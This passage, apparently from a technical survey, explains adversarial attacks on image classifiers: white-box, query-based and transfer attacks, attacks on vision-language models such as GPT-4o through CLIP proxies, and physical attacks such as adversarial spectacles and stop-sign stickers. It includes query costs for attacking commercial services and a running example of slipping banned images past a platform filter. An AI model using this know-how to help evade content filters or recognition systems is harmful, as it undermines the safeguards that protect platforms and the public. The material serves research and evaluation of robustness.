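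Carlini and Wagner's untargeted attacks on Inception v3 succeeded on every picture in all three norms. The L0 attack changed an average of 48 pixels out of 89,401. In the L∞ attack, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.004, about one 8-bit step. They write that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can produce any desired label, but the average was that small only for untargeted attacks. It was 0.006 for random target labels and 0.01, or about two and a half steps, for the least likely labels.

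In the platform example, all the weights are equally strong, so reaching the boundary takes a perturbation with an L1 length of 50, however the uploader distributes it. The uploader can turn 50 pixels from one extreme to the other or shift all 10,000 by 0.005. Real classifiers have uneven gradients, so a perturbation concentrated in the pixels with the largest gradients can reach the boundary with a smaller L1 length, and L1 attacks usually put large changes into few pixels. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the attacks depend on this concentration.

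They fixed the L1 budget at 4 for the small CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and 20 for ImageNet, then capped how much any single value could change. They tested caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 and compared the results with uncapped attacks. They ran three existing L1 attacks against six ordinary classifiers, for 18 combinations, and projected onto the budget and the cap together after every step. For each combination, they recorded the tightest cap that preserved at least 95% of the uncapped attack's success.

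That cap was 32/255 or lower in all 18 cases. At the selected caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success rate, while the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80%. The effective number of altered values, calculated as ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂², nearly tripled. For example, one attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded on 89.0% of pictures without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. At that cap, using the whole budget requires altering at least 1,275 values, compared with as few as 20 without a cap.

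The attack has to enforce the cap while it searches for a perturbation. When Shirian and colleagues computed an uncapped perturbation and trimmed its largest changes afterwards, one attack's success rate fell to 3.8%, 88 percentage points lower than when they enforced the cap throughout. Trimming removes part of the perturbation after the search has ended, when the attack can no longer adjust the rest to compensate.

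Networks trained to resist adversarial examples gave less uniform results. For two that were trained against L∞ attacks, even the loosest cap reduced the success of one of the L1 attacks by more than 5%, probably because a cap turns the attack into the kind of small, widespread change that such networks are trained to withstand. Testing them with capped attacks alone would miss their weakness to a few large changes.

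An attack on an ImageNet classifier succeeded on 63.5% of pictures with no cap on the perturbation and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed adversarial examples that existed. In a similar case on another classifier, running the attack five times instead of once reduced the capped version's lead from 4 percentage points to 2.

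### When the attack fails and the model is still weak

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but the search can go wrong and miss one that exists. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio et al., 2021) catalogues the ways this happens and provides a test for each.

The simplest fault is stopping too soon, and steps that are too small have the same effect. Pintor's group cites two evaluations of defences that used PGD with only 7 and 10 steps. To detect this problem, they check whether the best loss found so far was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps. A flat loss curve shows only that the search has settled. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), two networks trained with different budgets ended 20-step PGD runs with average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, although their robust accuracies were far apart.

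Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries could also discard a successful adversarial example, because it returned the last image of a run even if only an earlier one had fooled the model.

A badly chosen loss can lead the search away from the boundary. Cross-entropy depends only on the network's confidence in the correct class. If a network gives the correct class 40% and two other classes 30% each, the loss is 0.92 and the label is still right. If it gives the correct class 45% and a single rival 55%, the label is wrong but the loss is lower, at 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore ranks the first case above the second. *SDM* calls cases like the first "high-loss non-adversarial examples" and proposes maximising the gap between the strongest wrong class and the correct one instead.

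The choice of loss function in an attack affects published robustness figures. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) compared losses on 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks. With the same models and the same version of PGD, average robust accuracy was 54.8% using cross-entropy and 50.4% using Carlini and Wagner's loss.

Gradients can also vanish when a network's confidence p in the correct class is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to that class's score is p − 1, which becomes zero, and the other derivatives vanish with it. The attacker then has no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner found this in networks protected by defensive distillation, a training method that made the scores roughly a hundred times larger. Attacks based on cross-entropy stalled,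 while their own attack, which uses the scores directly, succeeded on every picture. Rounding can weaken an attack even when some gradient remains, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) cites work that identifies rounding as a fundamental cause of overestimated robustness.

A large gain in accuracy under PGD is therefore hard to interpret on its own. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026), training a small CIFAR-10 network by reinforcement learning raised its accuracy under PGD from about 5% to 56%. The paper attributes this to gradients that no longer guide the attack well. It also acknowledges that AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, can find adversarial directions even when gradients are unreliable.

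Pintor and colleagues check for a faulty attack, without needing to know the cause of the fault, by running it with no limit on the perturbation. The attacker can then replace the picture with one from another class, so adversarial examples exist, and an attack that finds none is faulty. Mądry and colleagues used similar reasoning to dispute an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.7. Any budget above 0.5 lets the attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can sort into the right classes. Passing the check does not prove that an attack is reliable, because the attack may still miss adversarial examples within a small budget.

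## Attacks by query and by transfer from another model

Computing a gradient by backpropagation requires the model's weights, which an attacker who can only send pictures to a hosted classifier does not have. If the service returns a score for every class, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change when the picture changes. If it returns only the top label, the attacker can search along the decision boundary. An attacker who sends no queries has to compute the perturbation on a proxy model and rely on it transferring to the target.

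### Estimating the gradient from scores

The most direct estimate comes from finite differences. The attacker raises one value of the picture slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

gᵢ ≈ (F(x + h·eᵢ) − F(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here F is a loss that the attacker calculates from the returned scores, h is a small number, and eᵢ is 1 at value i and 0 everywhere else. Each value takes two queries. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries, and a 20-step PGD run would take about six million.

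Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, made finite differences workable by never computing the full gradient. Their attack picks 128 values at random, estimates the slope for each, changes those values, and picks another 128. Otherwise it follows Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, except that it has only the softmax confidences and not the raw scores. It therefore takes logarithms, which costs the attacker almost nothing, because

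log pᵢ − log pₜ = fᵢ − fₜ

so the gap between two log confidences equals the gap between the raw scores.

On small pictures, ZOO's results were close to those of a white-box attack. Its untargeted attacks on a CIFAR-10 network always succeeded, with an average L2 perturbation of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. For Inception v3, the researchers computed the perturbation as a 32 × 32 picture and enlarged it, which cut the number of values to search from 268,203 to 3,072. They fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 photographs, using up to 384,000 queries for each. In a deliberately hard targeted case, they made the network label a bagel "grand piano", first succeeding after about 3.9 million queries.

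The researchers ran these tests on their own copies of the networks, with the finite-difference step h set to 0.0001. That is about a fortieth of the smallest pixel change an 8-bit image file can store, so an attacker who has to upload such files to a service would need a larger step.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, needed far fewer queries because they measured slopes along random directions instead of one value at a time. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds a pattern of random noise u to the picture, subtracts the same pattern, and compares the scores. With m such pairs and noise of strength σ, the estimate is

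g ≈ (1 / 2mσ) · Σ [F(x + σuⱼ) − F(x − σuⱼ)] · uⱼ

Each difference measures how steeply F rises along one pattern, and the sum gives the steepest patterns the most weight. Fifty noise patterns give only a crude estimate of a gradient with 268,203 entries, but PGD uses only the signs of these entries and takes many steps, so it can tolerate considerable error.

Ilyas and colleagues then measured how many more queries an attack needs as the service returns less information. They attacked Inception v3 with random target labels and an L∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13 levels in an 8-bit image.

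| What the classifier returns | Targeted success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence for every class | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its confidence | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the classifier reports only its top label and that label's confidence, its answer for the original picture leaves out the target class. The attacker therefore starts from a photograph of the target class and alternates between raising that class's score and tightening the limit on the distance from the original picture. When the classifier reports only the label, the attacker sends noisy copies of each picture and uses the number of times the classifier returns the target label as a substitute score. The experiments used 50 copies for each score and 50 noise patterns for each gradient, or about 2,500 queries per gradient, which explains most of the jump in the table.

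The researchers also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial labelling service that returned a varying number of labels with scores that were not probabilities. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced a picture that looks like a group of skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. This required a budget of 0.1, twice the one in the table. The result shows that such an attack can work on a commercial product, but one picture is not enough to estimate a success rate.

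Queries take time and money. Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries to its filter for indecent pictures, after the first 2,500. At that price, an attack using 11,550 queries would cost about $22, and one using 2.7 million would cost nearly $6,500. Google Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, so the smaller attack would take about six minutes there and the larger one 25 hours. A service can also set lower limits or look for long runs of similar pictures.

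### Random search with squares

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, showed that an attacker with scores can skip the gradient altogether. Their L∞ attack has a simple loop:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in each stripe by ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and reset each colour inside it to ε above or ε below the original, with one random sign per colour.
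3. Send the picture, and keep the change if it narrows the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival.
4. Repeat, using smaller squares as the search goes on, until the label changes.

Each attempt uses one query. The first squares cover 5% of the picture, so they are about 50 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 image. Squares suit convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture, because a square contains more complete filter positions than any other shape of the same area. In a test on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the attack took an average of 73 queries with squares and 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs.

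With a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per picture, the attack failed on 0.3% of pictures for Inception v3 and on none for two other ImageNet networks. The average number of queries ranged from 31 to 197. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the random stripes alone were usually enough. These attacks were untargeted, so the figures are not comparable with those for NES. The L2 version was weaker and failed on 7.1% of pictures for Inception v3.

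Square Attack doesn't use gradients, so it also works when a model's gradients are a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier that Mądry's group had trained to resist L∞ attacks. With an L2 budget of 2.5, the white-box attack PGD left the classifier's accuracy at 36.0% after 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack, which needs less access to the model, reduced it to 2.4%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this kind of case.

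### A Berkeley method that is also called ATLAS

These attacks each find only one adversarial example per picture. In *ATLAS-AL* (October 2026), the Berkeley researchers Gibson, Tomlin and Sastry proposed a way to find whole sets of them. They named their method ATLAS, for "Adaptive Trust-Regions for Latent Adversarial Searches". Their paper cites MITRE's catalogue of the same name as a separate work.

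The method generates new images instead of altering a given photograph. It uses an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture of a chosen class, and searches for lists whose pictures the target classifier assigns to a different chosen class. After each batch of queries, it fits a statistical model that predicts which lists will succeed, and corrects the predictions with a second model trained on the first one's errors. It then sends some queries near the predicted edge of the successful region to improve the predictions, and others well inside it to collect examples.

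Gibson and colleagues allowed their method 650 queries for each of 20 pairs of classes. Against an ImageNet classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, it succeeded at least once for every pair and found an average of 115 adversarial pictures per pair. SignHunter, an older score-based attack, found an average of 195 but failed on 15% of the pairs, and its pictures were clustered much more tightly. A third method, BayesOpt, also succeeded for every pair and reached its first success after an average of 102 queries, compared with 162 for Gibson and colleagues' method, but it stops after that first success.

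Such sets can help in auditing a classifier. When the researchers looked for stingrays that a classifier would label as great white sharks, every picture they recovered showed open ocean, which suggests the classifier relies on the background. The results need some caution because there is no original picture, and so no perturbation or budget. Whether a picture really shows a stingray depends on the generator. Random pictures from the same generator fooled the robust ImageNet classifier at least once for 55% of the pairs, so some failures are probably ordinary mistakes on generated images. The method would be of little use to an uploader trying to get one particular banned picture through.

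### Walking along the boundary

A label stays the same until the picture crosses a decision boundary, so the attacker learns nothing from small changes to the original picture. Label-only attacks therefore start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it towards the original. Lowd and Meek's spammers likewise started from a legitimate message and undid its differences from the spam.

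Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first such method to work on deep networks and ordinary photographs. For an untargeted attack it starts from random noise, and for a targeted one from any picture that the classifier puts in the target class. The uploader would start from a harmless picture that the platform accepts. Each round then has two moves:

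1. Take a random step sideways that keeps the distance to the original the same, and check that the label is still wrong.
2. If it is, take a small step towards the original and check again.

The attack keeps a move only if the label stays wrong. It uses the labels the classifier returns to set the length of its steps. The boundary is nearly flat close up, so about half of all short sideways steps should stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long. The attack ends when it can no longer get closer to the original image.

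Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with white-box attacks on three ImageNet networks. Its untargeted perturbations, measured by squared L2 distance, were slightly larger than DeepFool's and smaller than Carlini and Wagner's, though Carlini and Wagner's attack was run with its default settings. So an attacker who sees only labels can get about as close to the original image as one with full access to the model. However, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, considered the number of queries the Boundary Attack needs too high for real use.

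They saw that the Boundary Attack wastes information. When a random step gives the correct label again, the attack throws the step away, but the failure shows which side of the boundary that direction leads to. HopSkipJump uses the failures as well as the successes. Starting from a point x′ on the boundary, it sends B copies of the picture, each moved a short distance r in a random direction u, and computes

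v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x′ + r·u_b) · u_b

where φ is 1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Directions that lead to the wrong label count positively and the others negatively, so v points roughly straight across the boundary into the region of wrong labels. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright proved that the expected direction approaches the true gradient's as r shrinks. This holds only at the boundary, since further away all the copies get the same label and the sum is nearly pure noise.

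The attack then steps in the direction of v and runs a binary search along the line back to the original picture. Each query halves the segment that can contain the boundary, so ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length. The attack then estimates a new direction from that point. *HopSkipJumpAttack* reports that its attack needs significantly fewer queries than several earlier label-only methods. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparative study, also ranks the attack above the Boundary Attack for perturbation size and success rate.

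Later work reduced the number of queries needed for the binary search. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions without locating exactly where either one meets the boundary. The attacker only needs to find a distance at which one direction gives a wrong label and the other does not, and then keep the direction that gives the wrong label.

### Training a proxy on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, used labels in a different way. They spent their queries on building a copy of the target and then attacked the copy. Their attacker has no large training set and knows nothing about the target's design, but can collect a handful of suitable pictures and ask for their labels. The procedure runs as follows:

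1. Collect a small starting set, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Query the target for the label of each picture.
3. Train a proxy model on these pictures and labels.
4. For each picture, make a new one by moving every pixel a fixed step in the direction that most changes the proxy's score for that label.
5. Query the target for the new labels, retrain the proxy on the enlarged set, and repeat steps 4 and 5 several times.
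6. Compute adversarial examples on the finished proxy with a gradient attack, and send them to the target.

The fourth step limits the number of queries by choosing pictures where the labels are likely to change. When Papernot and colleagues trained on random noise instead, the proxy learned nothing useful. The set doubles in each round, so 100 starting pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. The team also described a variant that adds only a fixed number of pictures per round once the set is large enough.

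The main test in "Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" was against MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted neural networks for its customers. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits and 36 hours later got access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, but not to its design. They built one proxy from 150 MNIST test digits and another from 100 digits that they drew on a laptop trackpad. The proxies were only 81.2% and 67.0% accurate, but MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the first and 78.72% of those made with the second. A proxy's boundaries need to be in roughly the right places, which is possible even if it makes many mistakes.

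The team repeated the attack on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using logistic regression as the proxy. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples and Google's 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes the same kind of attack on both services and reports that adversarial examples transfer between models of the same type and between models that use different learning techniques.

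The attacks reached these high percentages under favourable conditions. The researchers attacked models they had trained through their own accounts on the companies' services, not classifiers that either company had built for its own use. The MetaMind attack used an L∞ budget of 0.3, about 76 brightness levels in an 8-bit image, which leaves digits legible but would be obvious on a photograph. Brendel and colleagues point out that the method suits data with little variation within each class, such as digits, and that nobody had shown it working on more complex images. Training a proxy to imitate a large ImageNet classifier would take a great many queries, so an attacker who works with photographs will usually do better to download a pretrained classifier.

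### What makes a perturbation transfer

Adversarial examples transfer better when the proxy's architecture is similar to the target's. Papernot and colleagues trained proxies with nine architectures to attack their own digit classifier. Examples from the proxy with the same architecture as the target fooled it 75.7% of the time, while the others' success rates ranged from 43.5% to 66.0%. They describe the effect of architecture as limited, despite this range. Removing all the convolutional layers caused the largest drop. The proxy's accuracy mattered less. On traffic signs, examples from a proxy with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two proxies with 71%.

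A larger budget also raises the transfer rate sharply. With one proxy, the rate rose from 22% at a budget of 0.25 to 85% at 0.5. However, a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every digit the same grey, so the second figure is weak evidence about the classifier. A larger κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack raises the transfer rate too.

Attacking several proxies at once also improves transfer. A perturbation that fools five different networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of any one of them, so it is more likely to fool a sixth. Brendel and colleagues cite 2016 work by Liu and others in which adversarial examples made on a group of models fooled the target up to 100% of the time in some settings.

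Targeted attacks transfer much less well than untargeted ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured the difference when they compared ZOO with Papernot's method, using proxies with the same architecture as the target model.

| Attack on the proxy | Pictures | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | MNIST | 40.6% | 7.5% |
| Fast gradient sign method | CIFAR-10 | 76.1% | 11.5% |
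| Carlini and Wagner | MNIST | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | CIFAR-10 | 25.3% | 5.3% |

The researchers who reported the drop were promoting a rival method and may not have got the best results from this one, but the drop appears in every row. A targeted perturbation has to move the picture into one particular class, and the boundaries of that class may differ between the two models. In the MetaMind test, as the budget grew, the hosted network labelled more and more of the altered digits "4" or "8", regardless of the original digit, so an attacker who wanted a "2" would mostly have failed.

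Liu's group also tried targeted transfer against Clarifai's commercial classifier, sending it no queries while they prepared the pictures. Ilyas and colleagues report that 18% of those examples produced the intended result. Their own query attack succeeded 93.6% of the time using only the top label and its confidence, though on a different classifier. The uploader's task is easier than these figures suggest, because a filter with two labels has only one wrong answer. But if a perturbation fails to transfer, the uploader learns little more than that the platform blocked the picture.

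An attacker with a proxy model and some queries can combine the two. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) treats a label-only attack as a search for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest, and uses proxy models to find promising directions. In one experiment, the target was CLIP, which was trained on millions of captioned images from the internet. Although the five proxies were trained very differently, on ImageNet's labels, they still made the search more effective.

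### From open image encoders to commercial models

Attackers now often use CLIP as the proxy. Many current services run on vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in ordinary words instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes. An image encoder in these models turns the picture into numbers for the language model. Because the weights of CLIP's image encoder are public, an attacker can alter a picture until CLIP represents it as something else, then send it to a commercial model in the hope that that model's encoder makes the same error.

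*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) uses the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP as the proxy, and its targets include GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers show the models CIFAR-10 pictures and instruct them to reply with only a category name, so that the models act as classifiers and a wrong category can be counted as a misclassification. With an open question, someone would have to judge whether the description was wrong.

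How strongly a successful attack supports transfer depends on the target model. Two of the open models in the same study, LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, use CLIP ViT-L/14 as their encoder. An attacker who works on that encoder has white-box access to the part of the model that processes the picture, so fooling either one is only weak evidence of transfer. Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL are better tests because they have different encoders.

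*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports progress in transferring attacks between open models that match pictures with captions. In one comparison involving ALBEF, a model of this kind, the paper's attack pushed the correct caption out of first place in 57.2% of cases and out of the top ten in 27.3%. The best of three earlier attacks pushed it out of first place in 43.3%. The paper also targets GPT-4.1-Nano, GPT-5-Nano and GPT-5-Mini, small versions of commercial models. The caption figures are a poor guide to how well the attack would work on those models, because the correct caption can lose first place to another close match while a model that describes the picture in words still gets it right.

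## Perturbations in the physical world

In the attacks described so far, the attacker gives the classifier an image file. A car or a face-recognition camera takes its own pictures, so the attacker has to alter an object in front of it, and the perturbation may be lost between the object and the classifier.

### How a perturbation gets lost

The linear filter from the earlier worked example has 10,000 weights, each 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs alternate along each row of the picture, the best perturbation also alternates, darkening one pixel and brightening the next. If the camera then blurs the picture so that each pixel becomes the average of itself and its right-hand neighbour, the changes cancel. If the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, every change lines up with a weight of the opposite sign, and the perturbation raises the score that the attacker wanted to lower. When the signs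 change only every 20 pixels, the same blur removes a twentieth of the effect and the same shift removes a tenth. A standard gradient attack does not favour the coarser pattern, because both patterns work equally well when applied directly to an image file.

Printing and photographing a perturbation alters it in several ways at once. A greater distance acts like a blur, because each camera pixel covers more of the object. A change of angle moves and stretches the pattern. Printers can produce only some colours, and those inexactly. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured this colour error by printing and scanning perturbations. It averaged 22.9 per pixel, whereas the perturbations that fooled their face-recognition network in digital form changed each pixel of the face by an average of only 1.7.

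### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether ordinary adversarial examples still work after being printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool Inception v3, printed them on an office printer beside unaltered copies, and photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the paper. Codes in the corners of each page let software straighten the photograph and cut out the pictures. They used 102 pictures in each experimental setting.

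Inception v3 correctly labelled 36.4% of the photographed adversarial pictures made with the fast gradient sign method and a perturbation limit of 16 levels, almost the same as the 36.3% for the original digital files. It correctly labelled 79.8% of the photographed clean pictures, so it mislabelled about one in five without any attack.

In a second test, the researchers kept only pictures that the network labelled correctly before the change and wrongly, with at least 80% confidence, after it. They measured the "destruction rate", the share of these adversarial pictures that the network labelled correctly again after they were printed and photographed.

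| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One signed step | 49.5% | 32.4% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Repeated steps, any wrong label | 80.8% | 77.5% | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Repeated steps, least likely label | 93.1% | 91.9% | 88.9% | 87.5% |

The attacks that work best on image files were therefore the least likely to survive in the physical world. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the subtler patterns that repeated steps produce. Examples that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence did not survive better either. For the untargeted attack with repeated steps and a budget of 16, the destruction rate was 60.0% for these examples and 40.4% for randomly chosen ones.

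The team also used a computer to apply distortions one at a time to 1,000 pictures. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the untargeted examples and fewer than 20% of the targeted ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, up to 80% or 90% of the examples made with repeated steps. The JPEG result also matters to the uploader, who doesn't print pictures, because a platform may compress them before classifying them.

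*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, calls these test conditions limited because the print was directly in front of the camera and the light, distance and angle varied little. The review also notes that the printed pictures fooled a phone app running a model that the researchers had not used to make them. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with an iPhone and perturbation budgets of 2 to 16 levels, and found that printing destroyed the ordinary one-step and PGD perturbations. When the attack computed its loss from the network's outputs for the printed and photographed pictures, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. These perturbations worked in print but did poorly as digital files.

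### Spectacle frames

Sharif's group made perturbations for people to wear. The researchers printed patterned spectacle frames at a cost of about $0.22 each, stuck them to real frames, and tried to fool two face-recognition networks that they had trained, one on 10 people and the other on 143. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face picture. To impersonate person t, the attacker solves

minimise Σ J(x + δ, t) + λ₁ · TV(δ) + λ₂ · NPS(δ)

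where the sum runs over a set of photographs x of the wearer, so that one pattern has to work for slightly different poses. During the search, the program also moves the frames by up to three pixels and turns them by up to four degrees. TV grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patterns. NPS, the "non-printability score", is high for colours that the printer can't produce.

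Three of the authors wore the frames. In the table, "dodging" means that the network identified the wearer as anyone else. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence passed a threshold like one an operator would set.

| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
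| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The wearers stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows and kept a neutral expression. These conditions are closer to those at a door inside a building than to those on a street. None of Wearer C's pictures in the ordinary frames fooled the smaller network, so his results against it come from larger frames.

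The experiment had a weak control. The networks recognised all three people without the frames, but the paper reports no test with plain frames, which would separate the effect of the computed pattern from that of wearing bulky glasses. Sharif and colleagues suspect that the smaller network associated glasses with C, the only one of its ten people who wore them in the training pictures. B was impersonating C on that network, so part of B's 88% may come simply from wearing glasses. On Face++, a commercial service, randomly coloured glasses were enough to dodge recognition in several pictures. The computed impersonations also worked there, but only on digital images.

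### Expectation over transformation

A set of photographs covers only the conditions in which somebody took them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replaced the photographs with random transformations that a computer can generate without limit. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for one altered image x′ that gets the chosen label t on average:

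minimise E[ J(r(x′), t) + λ · ‖LAB(r(x′)) − LAB(r(x))‖₂ ]

Here r is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change of light, drawn from a range that the attacker chooses, and E is the average over all such draws. LAB converts colours to a scale on which distance roughly matches the difference people see, and λ sets the size of the penalty for visible changes. The attacker can't compute the average exactly, so each step of the search draws a few transformations, computes the gradient through each, and follows the mean gradient. If a filter responds to both fine and coarse patterns, the search ends up with the coarse ones, because the fine ones have little effect when averaged over blurs and shifts.

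EOT also works for solid objects. The image x is then the coloured surface of a 3D model, and r draws the model from a random viewpoint. For a fixed viewpoint, every pixel on the screen is a weighted sum of surface pixels plus a constant, so

r(x) = Mx + b

and the gradient passes through it easily. For printed objects, Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation, light from half to double strength, camera noise, and errors of up to 30% in each colour channel.

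"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle designed to make Inception v3 label it "rifle" and a 3D-printed baseball designed to make it answer "espresso". The researchers chose both labels at random and took 100 photographs of each object while walking around it.

| Object | Chosen label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
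| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled unaltered prints of the same objects correctly every time, so neither the printing nor the odd viewpoints caused the errors. Many of the turtle's other wrong labels were related to the target label, such as "revolver" and "holster".

According to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), Lu and others had argued in 2017 that such attacks were hard to achieve under realistic changes of view. The turtle was a counterexample to this general claim, since one fixed pattern worked from nearly every side. But the attackers had full access to the network, made the whole object, and tested only two prints. The method is also not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range of transformations, and a wider range needs a larger perturbation. In simulation, 200 textures for ten objects got the chosen label from 83.4% of viewpoints on average, but the standard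 deviation was 21.7 percentage points, so some worked poorly.

### Patches and road signs

EOT averages over views of one object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, also averaged over scenes, to make a sticker that works wherever somebody puts it. They dropped the limit on how much each pixel may change, and solved

minimise E[ J(A(p, x, l, r), t) ]

where A pastes the patch p into a random photograph x at a random place l, after a random change r in its size and angle. In their demonstration, VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the printed patch beside the banana, it answered "toaster" with 99%. They think that the patch exploits the single label that such classifiers give each picture, because the network has to choose the most striking thing in view. They would therefore expect an object detector, which labels several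 things separately, to report a toaster at the patch and still see the banana.

The patch worked much better than a picture of a real toaster, so its effect does not come only from adding a toaster to the scene. However, the success rates in *Adversarial Patch* are for patches pasted into photographs by computer, with 400 test pictures for each patch size, and the paper gives no rate for printed patches. On Demitasse, a recognition app it wasn't designed for, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture.

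In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017, published at a conference in 2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues attacked an existing object, a full-sized American stop sign. They computed the perturbation by averaging over both real photographs of the sign and simulated changes, arguing that simulation alone can miss physical effects. A mask confined the perturbation to chosen parts of the sign. To choose those parts, they first ran the attack over the whole sign with an L1 penalty to find where the classifier was most sensitive, then computed the final stickers for those areas.

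The researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed it with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. They built both classifiers themselves, one for American signs and one mainly for German signs.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Chosen label, 15 positions | Chosen label, drive-by |
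|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole sign (poster) | American | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | American | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The target label was Speed Limit 45 for the American classifier and Speed Limit 80 for the German one. Eykholt and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier correctly labelled an unaltered sign from the same position. The American classifier did so in every test.

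### Imperceptible, inconspicuous and localised

Writers on physical attacks often use these three words interchangeably. A perturbation is imperceptible if people can't see it when they look. The perturbations with the smallest budgets in the printed-photograph tests come close to this, and they survived being photographed least often. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a physical perturbation can't be arbitrarily faint, because the camera has to register it.

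An inconspicuous perturbation may be plainly visible but does not arouse suspicion. Patterned spectacles and graffiti on a road sign aim for this, but Sharif's group acknowledges that only a study with human observers could properly establish whether they succeed. The answer also depends on where the observer is. *Adversarial camera stickers* puts a dotted sticker on the camera and leaves the objects in the scene untouched. A person watching the pictures is meant to overlook the sticker.

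A localised perturbation stays within one area, but how visible it is can vary. The toaster patch is small and garish. Brown's group also made less conspicuous patches that resembled a tie-dyed peace sign and still often fooled the classifiers. A defence that looks for tiny changes across the whole picture may miss a patch, and a guard who would notice a patch can't see a faint pattern.

### Tests on commercial cars

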